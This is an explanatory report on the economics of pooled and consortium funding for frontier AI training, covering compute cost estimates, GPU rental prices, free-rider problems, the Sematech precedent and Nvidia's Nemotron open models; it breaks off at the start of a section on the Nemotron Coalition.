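# Pooled and consortium training of frontier AI models: who pays for the compute and who controls the result

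## What does a frontier training run cost, and which parts can be shared?

In pooled training, several parties share the cost of building one AI model. Chipmakers, cloud companies, universities, donors or governments may contribute, in money or in kind. They form a consortium when they fund or build the model together under agreed rules. Interest in pooling centres on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time, because few organisations can afford to build one alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected rising costs to put the largest projects beyond any academic group, open-source group or start-up. Start-ups have proved the exception. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and counts Google and Amazon among its shareholders, had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to its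 share prospectus, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Universities and non-profit groups have no comparable funding, so they need to know which costs others could cover.

### What training involves

A large language model is a mathematical function that predicts text using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. A training run is the continuous computation that sets these weights from data. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make the next predictions slightly better. In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further on worked examples and, through reinforcement learning, on its own attempts at tasks, which a person or a program scores. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model,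 and everyone else must get access through the holder.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model also comes with its code and either its training data or the recipe for assembling them. Marin, a project of the American non-profit Open Athena, is fully open. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) lists weights, intermediate checkpoints, data recipe and code among the project's releases. An outside group can use and adapt an open-weight model, but it needs the recipe and the code to repeat the training or improve on it. Neither kind of release provides computers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) treats openness as a matter of degree because even a system under an open licence is out of reach of people who lack the data,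 computers and skills to operate it.

Compute is the computing power needed to train or run a model. It can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or in GPU-hours, which are hours of work by one AI chip. Chips differ in speed, so a GPU-hour means little unless the chip is named. Nvidia's H100 is a common yardstick, even though faster chips are now on sale. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures large developers' chip fleets in H100-equivalents.

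### From operations to money

A rule of thumb gives the size of a pretraining run:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses every active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. The rule counts only active parameters because many recent models, called mixtures of experts, use only a small part of the network for each token. It leaves out some smaller terms, such as the extra computation that very long texts require. Epoch AI uses the same two quantities, active parameters and training tokens, to estimate the compute behind some models, including Aramco's Metabrain.

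The step from operations to money is a division and a multiplication. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this form:

cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The 3,600 turns seconds into hours. Take a model with 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, the dimensions of Marin's largest run, and suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second at a rent of $2.50 an hour:

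6 × (23 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 operations

2.5 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.2 × 10^9 chip-seconds ≈ 1.7 million GPU-hours

1.7 million GPU-hours × $2.50 ≈ $4.3 million

A cluster of 1,000 chips would finish in about 72 days, if nothing broke.

Both assumptions make the cost estimate low. The H100's peak in the usual 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, so the example supposes that the run achieves 40 percent of peak. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, though their figures are for the H800, a variant with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. The run takes 2.0 million GPU-hours at 35 percent and 4.7 million at 15 percent. With their range of rents, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the bill is between $3 million and $14 million. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which they put the chip's peak at 1.513 × 10^15 operations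 per second, would cut the cost by about a third if the run achieved the same share of peak.

One-year H100 contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the example costs $4.7 million. Rents normally fall as chips age, but demand has exceeded supply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents rose 35 percent between January and October 2026, while rents for the newer B200 rose 120 percent.

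A few million dollars is enough to pretrain a respectable model, but not a frontier one. The example uses about an eighth of the compute that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The first model that Epoch AI places above 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and extrapolation from past growth suggested about 30 such models by the start of 2027. By the formula above, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimates a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The middle of those ranges gives roughly 200 million GPU-hours, more than a hundred times the example. At $2 or a little more per hour, that would cost between $400 million and $500 million.

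The growth rate of the cost of the most expensive runs is less certain than it was. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1, and projected runs of over $1 billion by 2027. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts data from Epoch's database that put the most expensive run at hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. That is close to a doubling each year, at the bottom of the earlier range. Growth may be slower partly because OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a departure from trend that Epoch expected to be temporary. The database can also include only runs for which outsiders have enough information to make an estimate.

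### Why the leading developers spend billions

The final training runs of released models account for a small part of what a leading developer spends on research in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into these runs. The total relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors that September and on Epoch's guess that OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over two years in its accounts. Spending for the last quarter is therefore a projection. Denain and Wu later found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

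The remainder is spent working out what to run. Developers try ideas at several scales, rehearse a large run with smaller "derisking" runs, use existing models to write synthetic training data, and train models that they never release. Jobs fail, and chips sit idle while engineers look for the fault. Because of this idle time, the final run probably accounts for a larger share of the operations than of the dollars. Reinforcement learning adds a further cost that the rule of six does not capture, because the model has to generate long attempts at each task before anyone can score them. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, and Denain and Wu assume that this stage reaches at most about 20 percent of peak speed.

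A pooled project's compute budget depends heavily on how much of this exploration it can skip. A developer that follows the leaders can read their papers, train on their models' outputs, or be encouraged by knowing that something works, so it should be able to put more of its compute into the final run. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's does not. The evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say, because it covers only three companies and has wide error bars. A consortium that budgets only for the final run will run short if it has to do some of the exploration itself.

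Research compute is itself one of several expenses. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three developers, using press reports for Anthropic and share prospectuses for the other two.

| US$ millions (share of expenses) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, including final runs | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
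| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), with other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic's prospectus has since put its 2025 compute bill at $7.3 billion, close to the $6.8 billion total of the first two rows. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, but Anthropic does not disclose how much of that was training. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion.

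OpenAI is even larger. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) draws on the company's audited accounts for 2025, which Zitron obtained. Research and development cost $19.18 billion that year, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) reports from the same documents that $10.59 billion of the 2025 research and development spending went to Microsoft. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents. In an hour, those chips do as much computation as the entire $4.3 million example requires.

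Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts available at the end of 2025. A developer that rents avoids the up-front payment, and the hourly price in the formula already includes a share of the chips, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit. But renting on a large scale usually requires a long commitment. SemiAnalysis reports that most large specialist providers want terms of at least a year, and that AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which cover 24,000 chips or more. A project that needs a cluster for a single three-month run doesn't fit these terms well. Small rentals can also be hard to find. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half had none left.

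The price of compute also depends on how many chips are rented together and how fast the network between them is. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract rents for Nvidia's newest chips fell by 10 percent in November 2026. It also reports Elon Musk's statement that large blocks with fast networks were getting more expensive, while blocks below about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper where network speed mattered little. Musk's companies both rent computing capacity and rent it out, so he has an interest in what people believe about prices. If he is right, an average hourly rent understates the cost of a large training run, which needs a fast network because its chips must exchange data constantly.

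### What partners can contribute, and what it is worth

Partners can contribute cash, chip time, compute credits, staff, data, software, or power and building space. Cash is the most useful because it pays for whatever is missing, including salaries. Chip time is an allocation on machines the partner owns or controls, and it ties the project to a particular chip, place and period. Compute credits are prepaid use of one provider's cloud. Engineers on loan bring knowledge of what fails at scale, which a new project could otherwise gain only from its own failed runs. A data partner may hold text that nobody can collect from the web, or do the laborious work of cleaning data.

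A partner that supplies electricity covers only a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the full development cost of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with 47 to 67 percent for hardware and 29 to 49 percent for research staff. A site that already has a grid connection can still be very valuable to a partner that would otherwise wait years for one.

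Equal amounts of credit with five providers can pay for experiments but not for a conventional final run, which occupies one tightly connected cluster for weeks or months. Open Athena based its forecast of its large run's performance on runs 300 times smaller. If that ratio refers to compute, each smaller run would cost about $14,000 at the rates used above, which a single university department could afford. Partners can also easily divide synthetic data generation and testing. Research makes up most of the compute bill and is easier to spread over many donors than the final run, which tends to need one donor or rental provider with a great many chips in one place.

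Contributions in kind are difficult to value because chip time has several prices. Providers post a list price for customers without a contract, and large buyers negotiate a lower one. In the week when EconoTimes reported transactions at $2.74 an hour, the median advertised rate for the same chip was $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that hyperscalers, the few very large general cloud companies, list the same chip at three to six times the lowest rates of "neoclouds", the specialist firms that mainly rent out AI chips. The October 2026 prices in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) include $5.97 an hour for reserved blocks at Amazon Web Services and $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its list price to $4.50 that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The choice among these prices can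 nearly triple the apparent cost of the example run.

| Price basis for one H100-hour | Price | Same 1.7 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $4.1 million |
| Transactions, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $4.7 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $6.1 million |
| Nebius list price, October 2026 (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $7.8 million |
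| Amazon reserved blocks, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $10.3 million |
| Azure list price, October 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $6.98 | $12.0 million |

Providers usually value credits at list price, which makes a gift look bigger than it is. Ten million dollars of credit at a list price of $6.98 an hour buys 1.4 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $3.9 million at the transaction price. The gap was wider in March 2025, when Azure and Amazon both charged $12.29 per H100-hour on demand. The market index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* averaged $3.60 that quarter. Techzine's *Anthropic raises $3.5 billion with new funding round* converted the $3.5 billion into 285 million GPU-hours at the on-demand rate, but it would have bought over 900 million at the index price.

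Some of the price difference is real. A hyperscaler's price may include faster networking, storage and support that the cheapest provider leaves out, and in a shortage a guaranteed block of chips can be worth more than the market price if nobody will sell at that price. Donating chips that would have stood idle costs their owner little more than electricity, whereas donating chips that customers are waiting to rent costs the owner the lost rent. Universities' internal rates can also differ from market rates. One university in north-western China charged 1.2 yuan an hour for a consumer-grade Nvidia chip that a rental platform offered at 1.92, though SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* warns against comparing the two directly, since subsidies and cost structures differ. To compare contributions, partners do better to record the hours used on each named chip,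 with its network and contract length, and to price everyone's hours at the going rate for that kind of contract.

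## When does it pay to share the cost of a model that everyone may use?

A company that helps pay for an open-weight model gets the same weights as a company that paid nothing. AI researcher Nathan Lambert still expects companies to pool their money for such models. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (Interconnects, April 2026), he describes a consortium as the only stable long-term way to fund open models near the frontier.

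### Lambert's case and the objections to it

Lambert expects that training a relevant model will soon cost billions of dollars, up from millions. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, also puts the all-in cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Those sums fit a whole development programme better than a single final training run.

As costs rise, a developer that gives away its best model forgoes more revenue. Meta has shifted its focus away from its open Llama models, and prominent staff have left two other open developers, Alibaba's Qwen team and the American non-profit Ai2. Lambert doubts that three Chinese start-ups, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, can keep paying for ever larger models that they release for free. He expects many companies to keep releasing smaller models, which customers adapt to narrow tasks, but fewer and fewer to release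 fully open models near the frontier.

Meanwhile, more companies will have built their work around open models. Few of them could afford to train a replacement, but Lambert thinks many would pay a tenth of the cost, or a fiftieth if the consortium grew large. In return they would get early access and some influence over choices such as the model's size. Nvidia is funding an early version of such a consortium, the Nemotron Coalition, but it might stop if its models began to compete with its biggest customers, if rival chips reduced its profits, or if it decided to keep its best model for itself.

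Lambert says he hates consortia, and his first instinct is that this one would fail. Training a good model requires a team that controls every part of the work and follows its own vision, which is hard to do while serving every possible user. He believes economic pressure will eventually overcome this difficulty, but he doesn't say when.

Readers of Interconnects raised other objections. One argued that companies can share the core of Linux, the free operating system, because they compete on the versions they build around it, whereas AI developers compete on the model itself, so each would want the shared model to stay behind its own. Another reader expected members to keep their best ideas about architecture and training efficiency to themselves. A further comment questioned whether a consortium is needed, since Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek have far more money behind them than the start-ups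 Lambert worries about, and Chinese companies may therefore go on releasing strong models without one.

The contrast with Linux is an argument against a consortium of AI developers. It is a much weaker argument against a consortium of banks, retailers and software firms. Those companies sell other things and lose nothing if the shared model is excellent, though they still have to decide whether to pay for it.

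### Why a worthwhile run may go unpaid

Lambert infers from a growing common need that companies will eventually meet it. Olson argued against this kind of inference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone in a group may want the same thing and gain from it, yet each member would rather the others paid. If members get the benefit either way, many will free-ride, using it without contributing.

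Suppose that a run costs $1,000 million and that ten firms each value the resulting model at $150 million. The model is worth $1,500 million to them together, so the run is worthwhile. If all ten pay $100 million, each comes out $50 million ahead. But the weights will be open, so a firm that refuses still gets its $150 million if the run goes ahead without it. All that its payment buys is a better chance of the run taking place. If joining raises that chance by 30 percentage points, then:

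expected gain from paying = 0.30 × $150 million = $45 million

The firm would pay $100 million for an expected benefit of $45 million, so it will join only if members-only benefits are worth more than the $55 million difference. Without such benefits, its joining would have to raise the chance that the run happens by at least 67 percentage points.

Dividing the bill among more firms does not solve the problem. Fifty firms would owe $20 million each. If each firm's effect on the chance of the run also fell to a fifth, or 6 percentage points, paying would bring it an expected $9 million, and members-only benefits would have to supply the other $11 million. That is 55 percent of the dues, as before, although the model is now worth $7.5 billion to the group. One firm in fifty may have no noticeable effect on whether the run happens. Olson concluded that groups whose members have no noticeable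 effect do not provide themselves with a shared good unless someone compels the members or rewards those who pay.

The organiser could promise to refund everyone if the run doesn't go ahead. In the ten-firm example, that persuades only a firm that thinks the run has less than a 15 percent chance of happening without it. Or the organiser could announce that the run will go ahead only if all ten pay. Each firm's payment would then decide whether the run happens, and each would gain by paying $100 million for a model worth $150 million to it. Olson objected to such schemes because a member whose consent is indispensable can hold out for better terms. The threat to cancel is also hard to believe, because nine firms could cover the missing share by paying $111 million each, and even seven would still gain at $143 million each. The rest would lose money only if a fourth firm refused, so up to three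 firms can hope to pay nothing, and all ten have reason to want to be among them. Olson called the outcome in groups of this size indeterminate, because a member might keep paying for fear that the others would stop if it stopped, but it might not.

The run is most likely to be funded when one member gains enough to pay for it alone. If the ten firms were joined by a chipmaker that expected the model to bring it $1,200 million in extra profit, the chipmaker would fund the run by itself and the others could use the model for nothing. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The chipmaker would still buy less training than would be best for the group. If another $100 million of training were worth $60 million to the chipmaker and $10 million to each of the ten firms, the total benefit would be $160 million, but the chipmaker would not buy it. A consortium built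 around such a sponsor would have to raise only the money for the extra training, which is much easier than the task Lambert describes.

Olson also distinguished between groups that welcome newcomers and groups that fear them. Firms lobbying for a lower tax want as many allies as possible, because another firm's tax cut costs them nothing. When the same firms try to keep a price high, each additional seller takes some of the gain. Companies that use a model in unrelated trades are like the firms lobbying for a tax cut. AI developers that want an advantage over one another are like the firms trying to keep a price high, so an open model is a poor investment for them however they split the cost.

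### What only members can have

The economist James Buchanan studied shared goods that a group can stop outsiders from using. Essential Scholars (2023) explains his theory of clubs with a swimming pool. Each additional member lowers the cost per person but leaves less room to swim. The best number of members and the best pool size depend on each other, so Buchanan solved for both at once. *Retrospectives*, an article on the history of the idea, traces it to his wish to let each person pay exactly what they want to pay for a shared good.

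Open weights do not fit this theory because copies cost almost nothing, users do not crowd one another, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A club has to form around something else that the organiser can withhold. Sematech, a research consortium that 14 American chipmakers formed in 1987 to catch up with Japanese competitors, tried several possibilities.

Sematech's budget was about $200 million a year. Members had to provide at least half, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The Defense Department paid nearly all the rest. Each company owed 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). If the government paid a similar share in the ten-firm example, it would almost solve the problem. Each firm would owe $50 million for an expected gain of $45 million,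 so members-only benefits worth slightly more than $5 million to each firm would be enough to make joining worthwhile.

Sematech's most direct reward to its members was early access to new equipment. At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members anything they had developed with Sematech's help. Sematech dropped this rule in 1991 after outsiders and the equipment makers objected. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), it did so because the equipment makers had to compete worldwide to succeed. Members kept the right to order new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months, according to Irwin and Klenow.

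A consortium could delay the public release of a model in the same way, but the delay would have to be long. Suppose a firm's $150 million of value arrives evenly over 18 months, and the run has a 60 percent chance of going ahead without the firm. If the firm stays out, it loses the early months of use to the delay only in that 60 percent of cases. To make up the missing $55 million, the delay must therefore withhold $92 million of value, which takes about 11 months. Outsiders would get the model after most of its useful life was over.

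Influence over the design is worth most to a firm with particular needs, such as one that wants a model small enough for its own servers. Members compete over the design because compute used to train one member's preferred size is not available for another's. Sematech's members had similar disputes. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million to about $130 million in two years, out of a 1991 budget of $233 million. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris all left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to handing out grants.

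Members also got trained staff back. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) counted 181 employees of member companies in Sematech's management and engineering posts that September, typically for two years. Irwin and Klenow later put the number at about 220 of 400 technical staff. They cite a GAO survey in which several executives said that technology spread most easily through personal contact. GAO also interviewed 19 engineers who had returned to their employers, and 14 rated their time at Sematech valuable or very valuable. For a company with little experience of training models, an engineer who has worked through a large run could be a better reason to join than the weights.

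The benefits of a common standard are harder to reserve for members, because non-members can use it too. Sematech's companies had about 80 percent of American chipmaking capacity, so when they agreed on common methods for testing equipment, suppliers had less need to customise their products for each buyer. Members' private advantage is the chance to steer the standard towards what they already make or own.

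Rules that reward members can also keep out the firms that need the most help. Sematech's dues were 2 percent of sales for a chipmaker with $50 million in sales, but 0.3 percent for one with $5 billion. GAO interviewed executives at ten non-member companies, and most said they had not joined because they were too small to afford the minimum dues. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership with access to part of the programme, which would also suit a university or start-up that wanted to join a model consortium.

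### When pooling leads to more research

Getting firms to join does not settle how much they will spend. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two rivals that first do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. An amount of research x lowers the firm's own unit cost by x and its rival's by βx. The spillover β runs from 0, when the rival learns nothing, to 1, when the rival benefits as much as the firm that did the work. Each firm's research costs γx²/2, so every further improvement is more expensive than the last. The research each firm chooses depends on whether it acts alone or agrees on the amount with its rival:

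alone: x = (a − A)(2 − β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

jointly: x = (a − A)(1 + β) ÷ [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Here a is the price at which demand falls to zero, A is the unit cost before any research, and b measures how quickly the price falls as the firms sell more. The firms do more research jointly when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, which means when β exceeds one half. If bγ is 2, for example, cooperation raises research by 78 percent at a spillover of 0.8 and cuts it by 40 percent at a spillover of 0.2. When spillovers are large, a firm acting alone does less research because much of its work helps a competitor, and an agreement lets both firms count that help as a gain. When spillovers are small, firms do research largely to take customers from each other, and they have less reason to do that if they maximise their joint profit.

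An open model has very large spillovers, so by this reasoning an agreement should increase what rivals spend on it. In a later correction to their article, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that general research spills over to rivals more than work on a specific product, which also favours sharing the cost of a general-purpose model. The predicted increase depends on the firms agreeing how much research each will do. Competition authorities may examine such an agreement, since Sovinsky found signs that research ventures can be used for collusion.

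Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) found in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* that technology improves less when firms pool their research but each sets its own spending than when they work separately. A joint venture that also coordinates spending generally does best for firms and consumers together. An open-model fund that relies on whatever its supporters choose to give each year resembles pooling without coordinated spending. Binding dues for several years come closer to coordination. Sematech, for example, required members to give two years' notice before leaving.

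### What Sematech did to its members' research

Flamm and Wang (2003) warn in *SEMATECH Revisited* that Sematech fits neither kind of joint venture exactly, because its members agreed to fund some projects together while competing through their own research. It also covered only part of the industry and had a subsidy, which the standard models leave out. Its effect on spending therefore has to be estimated from data.

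Irwin and Klenow examined whether Sematech raised or lowered its members' total research spending. Spending would rise if Sematech committed members to research that none would fund alone because too much of the benefit would go to other firms. It would fall if members shared work that each was already doing. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for each firm's usual level of research, its age and conditions in each year. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of roughly 1.4 percent of sales, which came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. They concluded that members had mainly been sharing work they would have done anyway.

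Their model can also be used to estimate the return. Fourteen members each paying 1 percent of sales, with the government matching them, would fund joint research equal to 28 percent of one member's sales. If each dollar of joint research replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total spending changes by 1 − 28θ percent of sales. A fall of 1.4 percent of sales implies that θ is about 0.09. Each dollar Sematech spent therefore saved each member only about nine cents, but a member saved about $2.40 for every dollar of dues. Without the government's half, it would have saved about $1.20, still more than it paid.

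These figures are uncertain. The sample included only six of the 14 members, and Flamm and Wang found that many of the other firms in it did not make comparable chips. They also found that the published results had swapped two sets of estimates and reported one fall as 1.04 percentage points instead of 0.01, though they confirmed another fall of 1.53 points. With data from more firms and years, the estimates varied widely. Flamm and Wang concluded that Sematech probably reduced members' research spending somewhat, but that this is little help in judging whether it deserved a subsidy. For example, if sharing the early stages of a project makes the later stages profitable, cooperation can lead firms to take on research they would otherwise have skipped.

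When the subsidy ended in 1996, Sematech's members kept the consortium going and paid more than before, which is evidence that they valued it. The recovery of the American chip industry is weaker evidence, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and demand had moved from memory chips towards microprocessors.

### Where the comparison with model training fails

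Sematech's members already spent about a tenth of their sales on research, so they had duplicate work to cut. A retailer that would never train its own model has no such work to cut. It gains only if the open model is cheaper, safer or more dependable than one it can rent, and a commercial developer can shrink that gain by lowering its prices. AI developers do have duplicate research to cut, but unlike the retailer, they have a reason to keep the shared model less capable than their own.

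A final training run is also harder to divide than Sematech's research was. Sematech had about 60 active projects in 1990 and 37 in 1992, and it survived the loss of three members by doing less. A final training run is a single project. If a tenth of the money disappears, the organiser can train a smaller model, but members may have little use for one that is much worse than what they can rent elsewhere. About 80 percent of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, and two years' notice suits such a programme. It suits model training less well, because a company that signs up for two years can't compare the models it will get with competitors that do not yet exist.

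Sematech could also keep its benefits among members more easily than a consortium that releases open weights. The ten outside companies that GAO consulted had generally gained little or nothing, partly because the know-how was most useful to people who had worked with it. Anyone with suitable computers can use open weights on the day of release.

The consortium did not design chips, and its rules barred it from selling them. Members shared information about manufacturing while competing on products, and many found they had been guarding similar secrets and struggling with similar faults. The nearest equivalent in AI is what developers learn before a final run about which experiments fail, how to clean the data, and what breaks on a large cluster. This exploratory work takes up most of a leading developer's research compute, so sharing the results could save members a great deal. A consortium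 could reserve that knowledge for members and still release the weights to everyone. The model would then be open-weight but not fully open, since members would be paying for exclusive access to the data recipe and code.

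## Why do chipmakers pay for models they give away?

A sponsor will pay the whole cost of a shared model if its own gain exceeds that cost. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, may be in that position with its Nemotron language models, which anyone can download for free. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. A free model that raised data-centre sales by 1 percent would add about $1 billion in revenue a quarter.

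### How a free model sells chips

Two products are complements if one sells better when the other becomes cheaper. Models and chips are complements because running a model takes chip time, even if the model is free.

Suppose customers run a million tasks on a closed model at $10 each. Of that, $4 pays for chip time, and the developer keeps $6 for research, staff and profit. Then someone releases an equally good model for free, and the price of a task falls to $4, all of which pays for chip time. If customers now run three million tasks, their total spending rises from $10 million to $12 million, but their spending on chip time triples from $4 million to $12 million.

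But the closed developer was buying chips too. If half of its $6 went on chip time for research, total spending on chip time was $7 million before the free model appeared. That share is plausible, since research compute made up 42 percent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025. The chipmaker then gains only if customers run more than 1.75 million tasks with the free model. If they run 1.5 million, the model it paid to train reduces its sales.

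A more efficient model raises this threshold. If the free model needs half as much chip time per task, customers must run 3.5 million tasks before chip spending exceeds $7 million. Nvidia advertises its models mainly for their efficiency, so it is counting on use to grow faster than chip time per task falls.

The sponsor also captures only part of any new spending, because people can run open weights on a rival's chips if the software supports them. To recover the cost of a model, it needs:

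extra chip spending = cost of the model ÷ (sponsor's share of that spending × sponsor's profit margin)

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. At that margin, if Nvidia won four-fifths of any new spending on chips, it would recover the cost of a $1 billion model once customers spent an extra $1.67 billion. Nvidia's share of that spending, $1.34 billion, is little more than one day of its data-centre sales. A rival with a tenth of the market and a 50 percent margin would need $20 billion of extra spending to recover the same cost. The rival does better to let Nvidia pay for the model, just as small members leave the largest to pay in Olson's account of groups with one large member.

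Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2026 that use of both open and closed models was growing fast and that both were "driving our sales" (Observer). An open model may also bring in new kinds of buyer. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the October quarter, and some of them, including Google, design their own chips. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, Briski (2026) offers Nvidia's models to organisations that want to run them on infrastructure they control. They need their own chips or a local provider that has them. The same work may even take more chips this way, because one company's machines tend to sit idle more often than a shared cloud's.

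The argument is weaker during a shortage. If Nvidia can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand may support prices but cannot raise the number sold until production grows. For now, a free model is worth more as insurance against a later fall in demand. Nvidia will need buyers for whatever it makes from the supplies it has committed to buy. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and Hardwareluxx reports that $203 billion of supply and capacity commitments fall in the 2028 fiscal year.

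### The Nemotron models

Nvidia has been developing its Nemotron models since 2023, according to Inc. Russia. In December 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced a third generation in three sizes, Nano, Super and Ultra, together with training datasets and practice tasks and software for reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a compact model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, followed in August 2026. Nvidia added Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and Bolt in October. It publishes datasets and training recipes along with the weights.

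The models are free to run on any suitable chip, but Nvidia designs them to run best on its own. In March, Nvidia (2026) advertised a fivefold gain in throughput for Nemotron 3 Ultra using NVFP4, a compact number format, on its Blackwell chips. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* describes the wider programme as partly a way to keep developers on Nvidia hardware. Designing models this way raises the sponsor's share of the new spending in the formula.

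Nvidia could also sell chips to people who run other companies' free models. Chinese open-weight models made up roughly 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2026, according to *Nvidia's $6b open-weight push highlights China's AI pressure* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By the complement argument, Nvidia benefits as much from a download of Alibaba's Qwen as from a download of its own Nemotron, if the model runs on an Nvidia chip.

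So Nvidia has reason to pay for its own model only if it can't count on that supply. Chinese developers might design their models for Chinese chips, Washington might restrict the models, or, as Lambert expects, the start-ups might stop giving their best work away. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese industry alliance, told Tao that Chinese developers had turned out not to need Nvidia's chips for training. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, gave a reason that fits this worry about supply when she said that companies and countries need open models they can rely on "from one generation to the next" (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models*, 2026).

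### Who supplies the chips for the coalition's model

Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies on 16 March 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). For the coalition's first project, Nvidia and the French company Mistral AI would develop a base model, which is a pretrained model that others can train further. This model would be the basis of the Nemotron 4 family.

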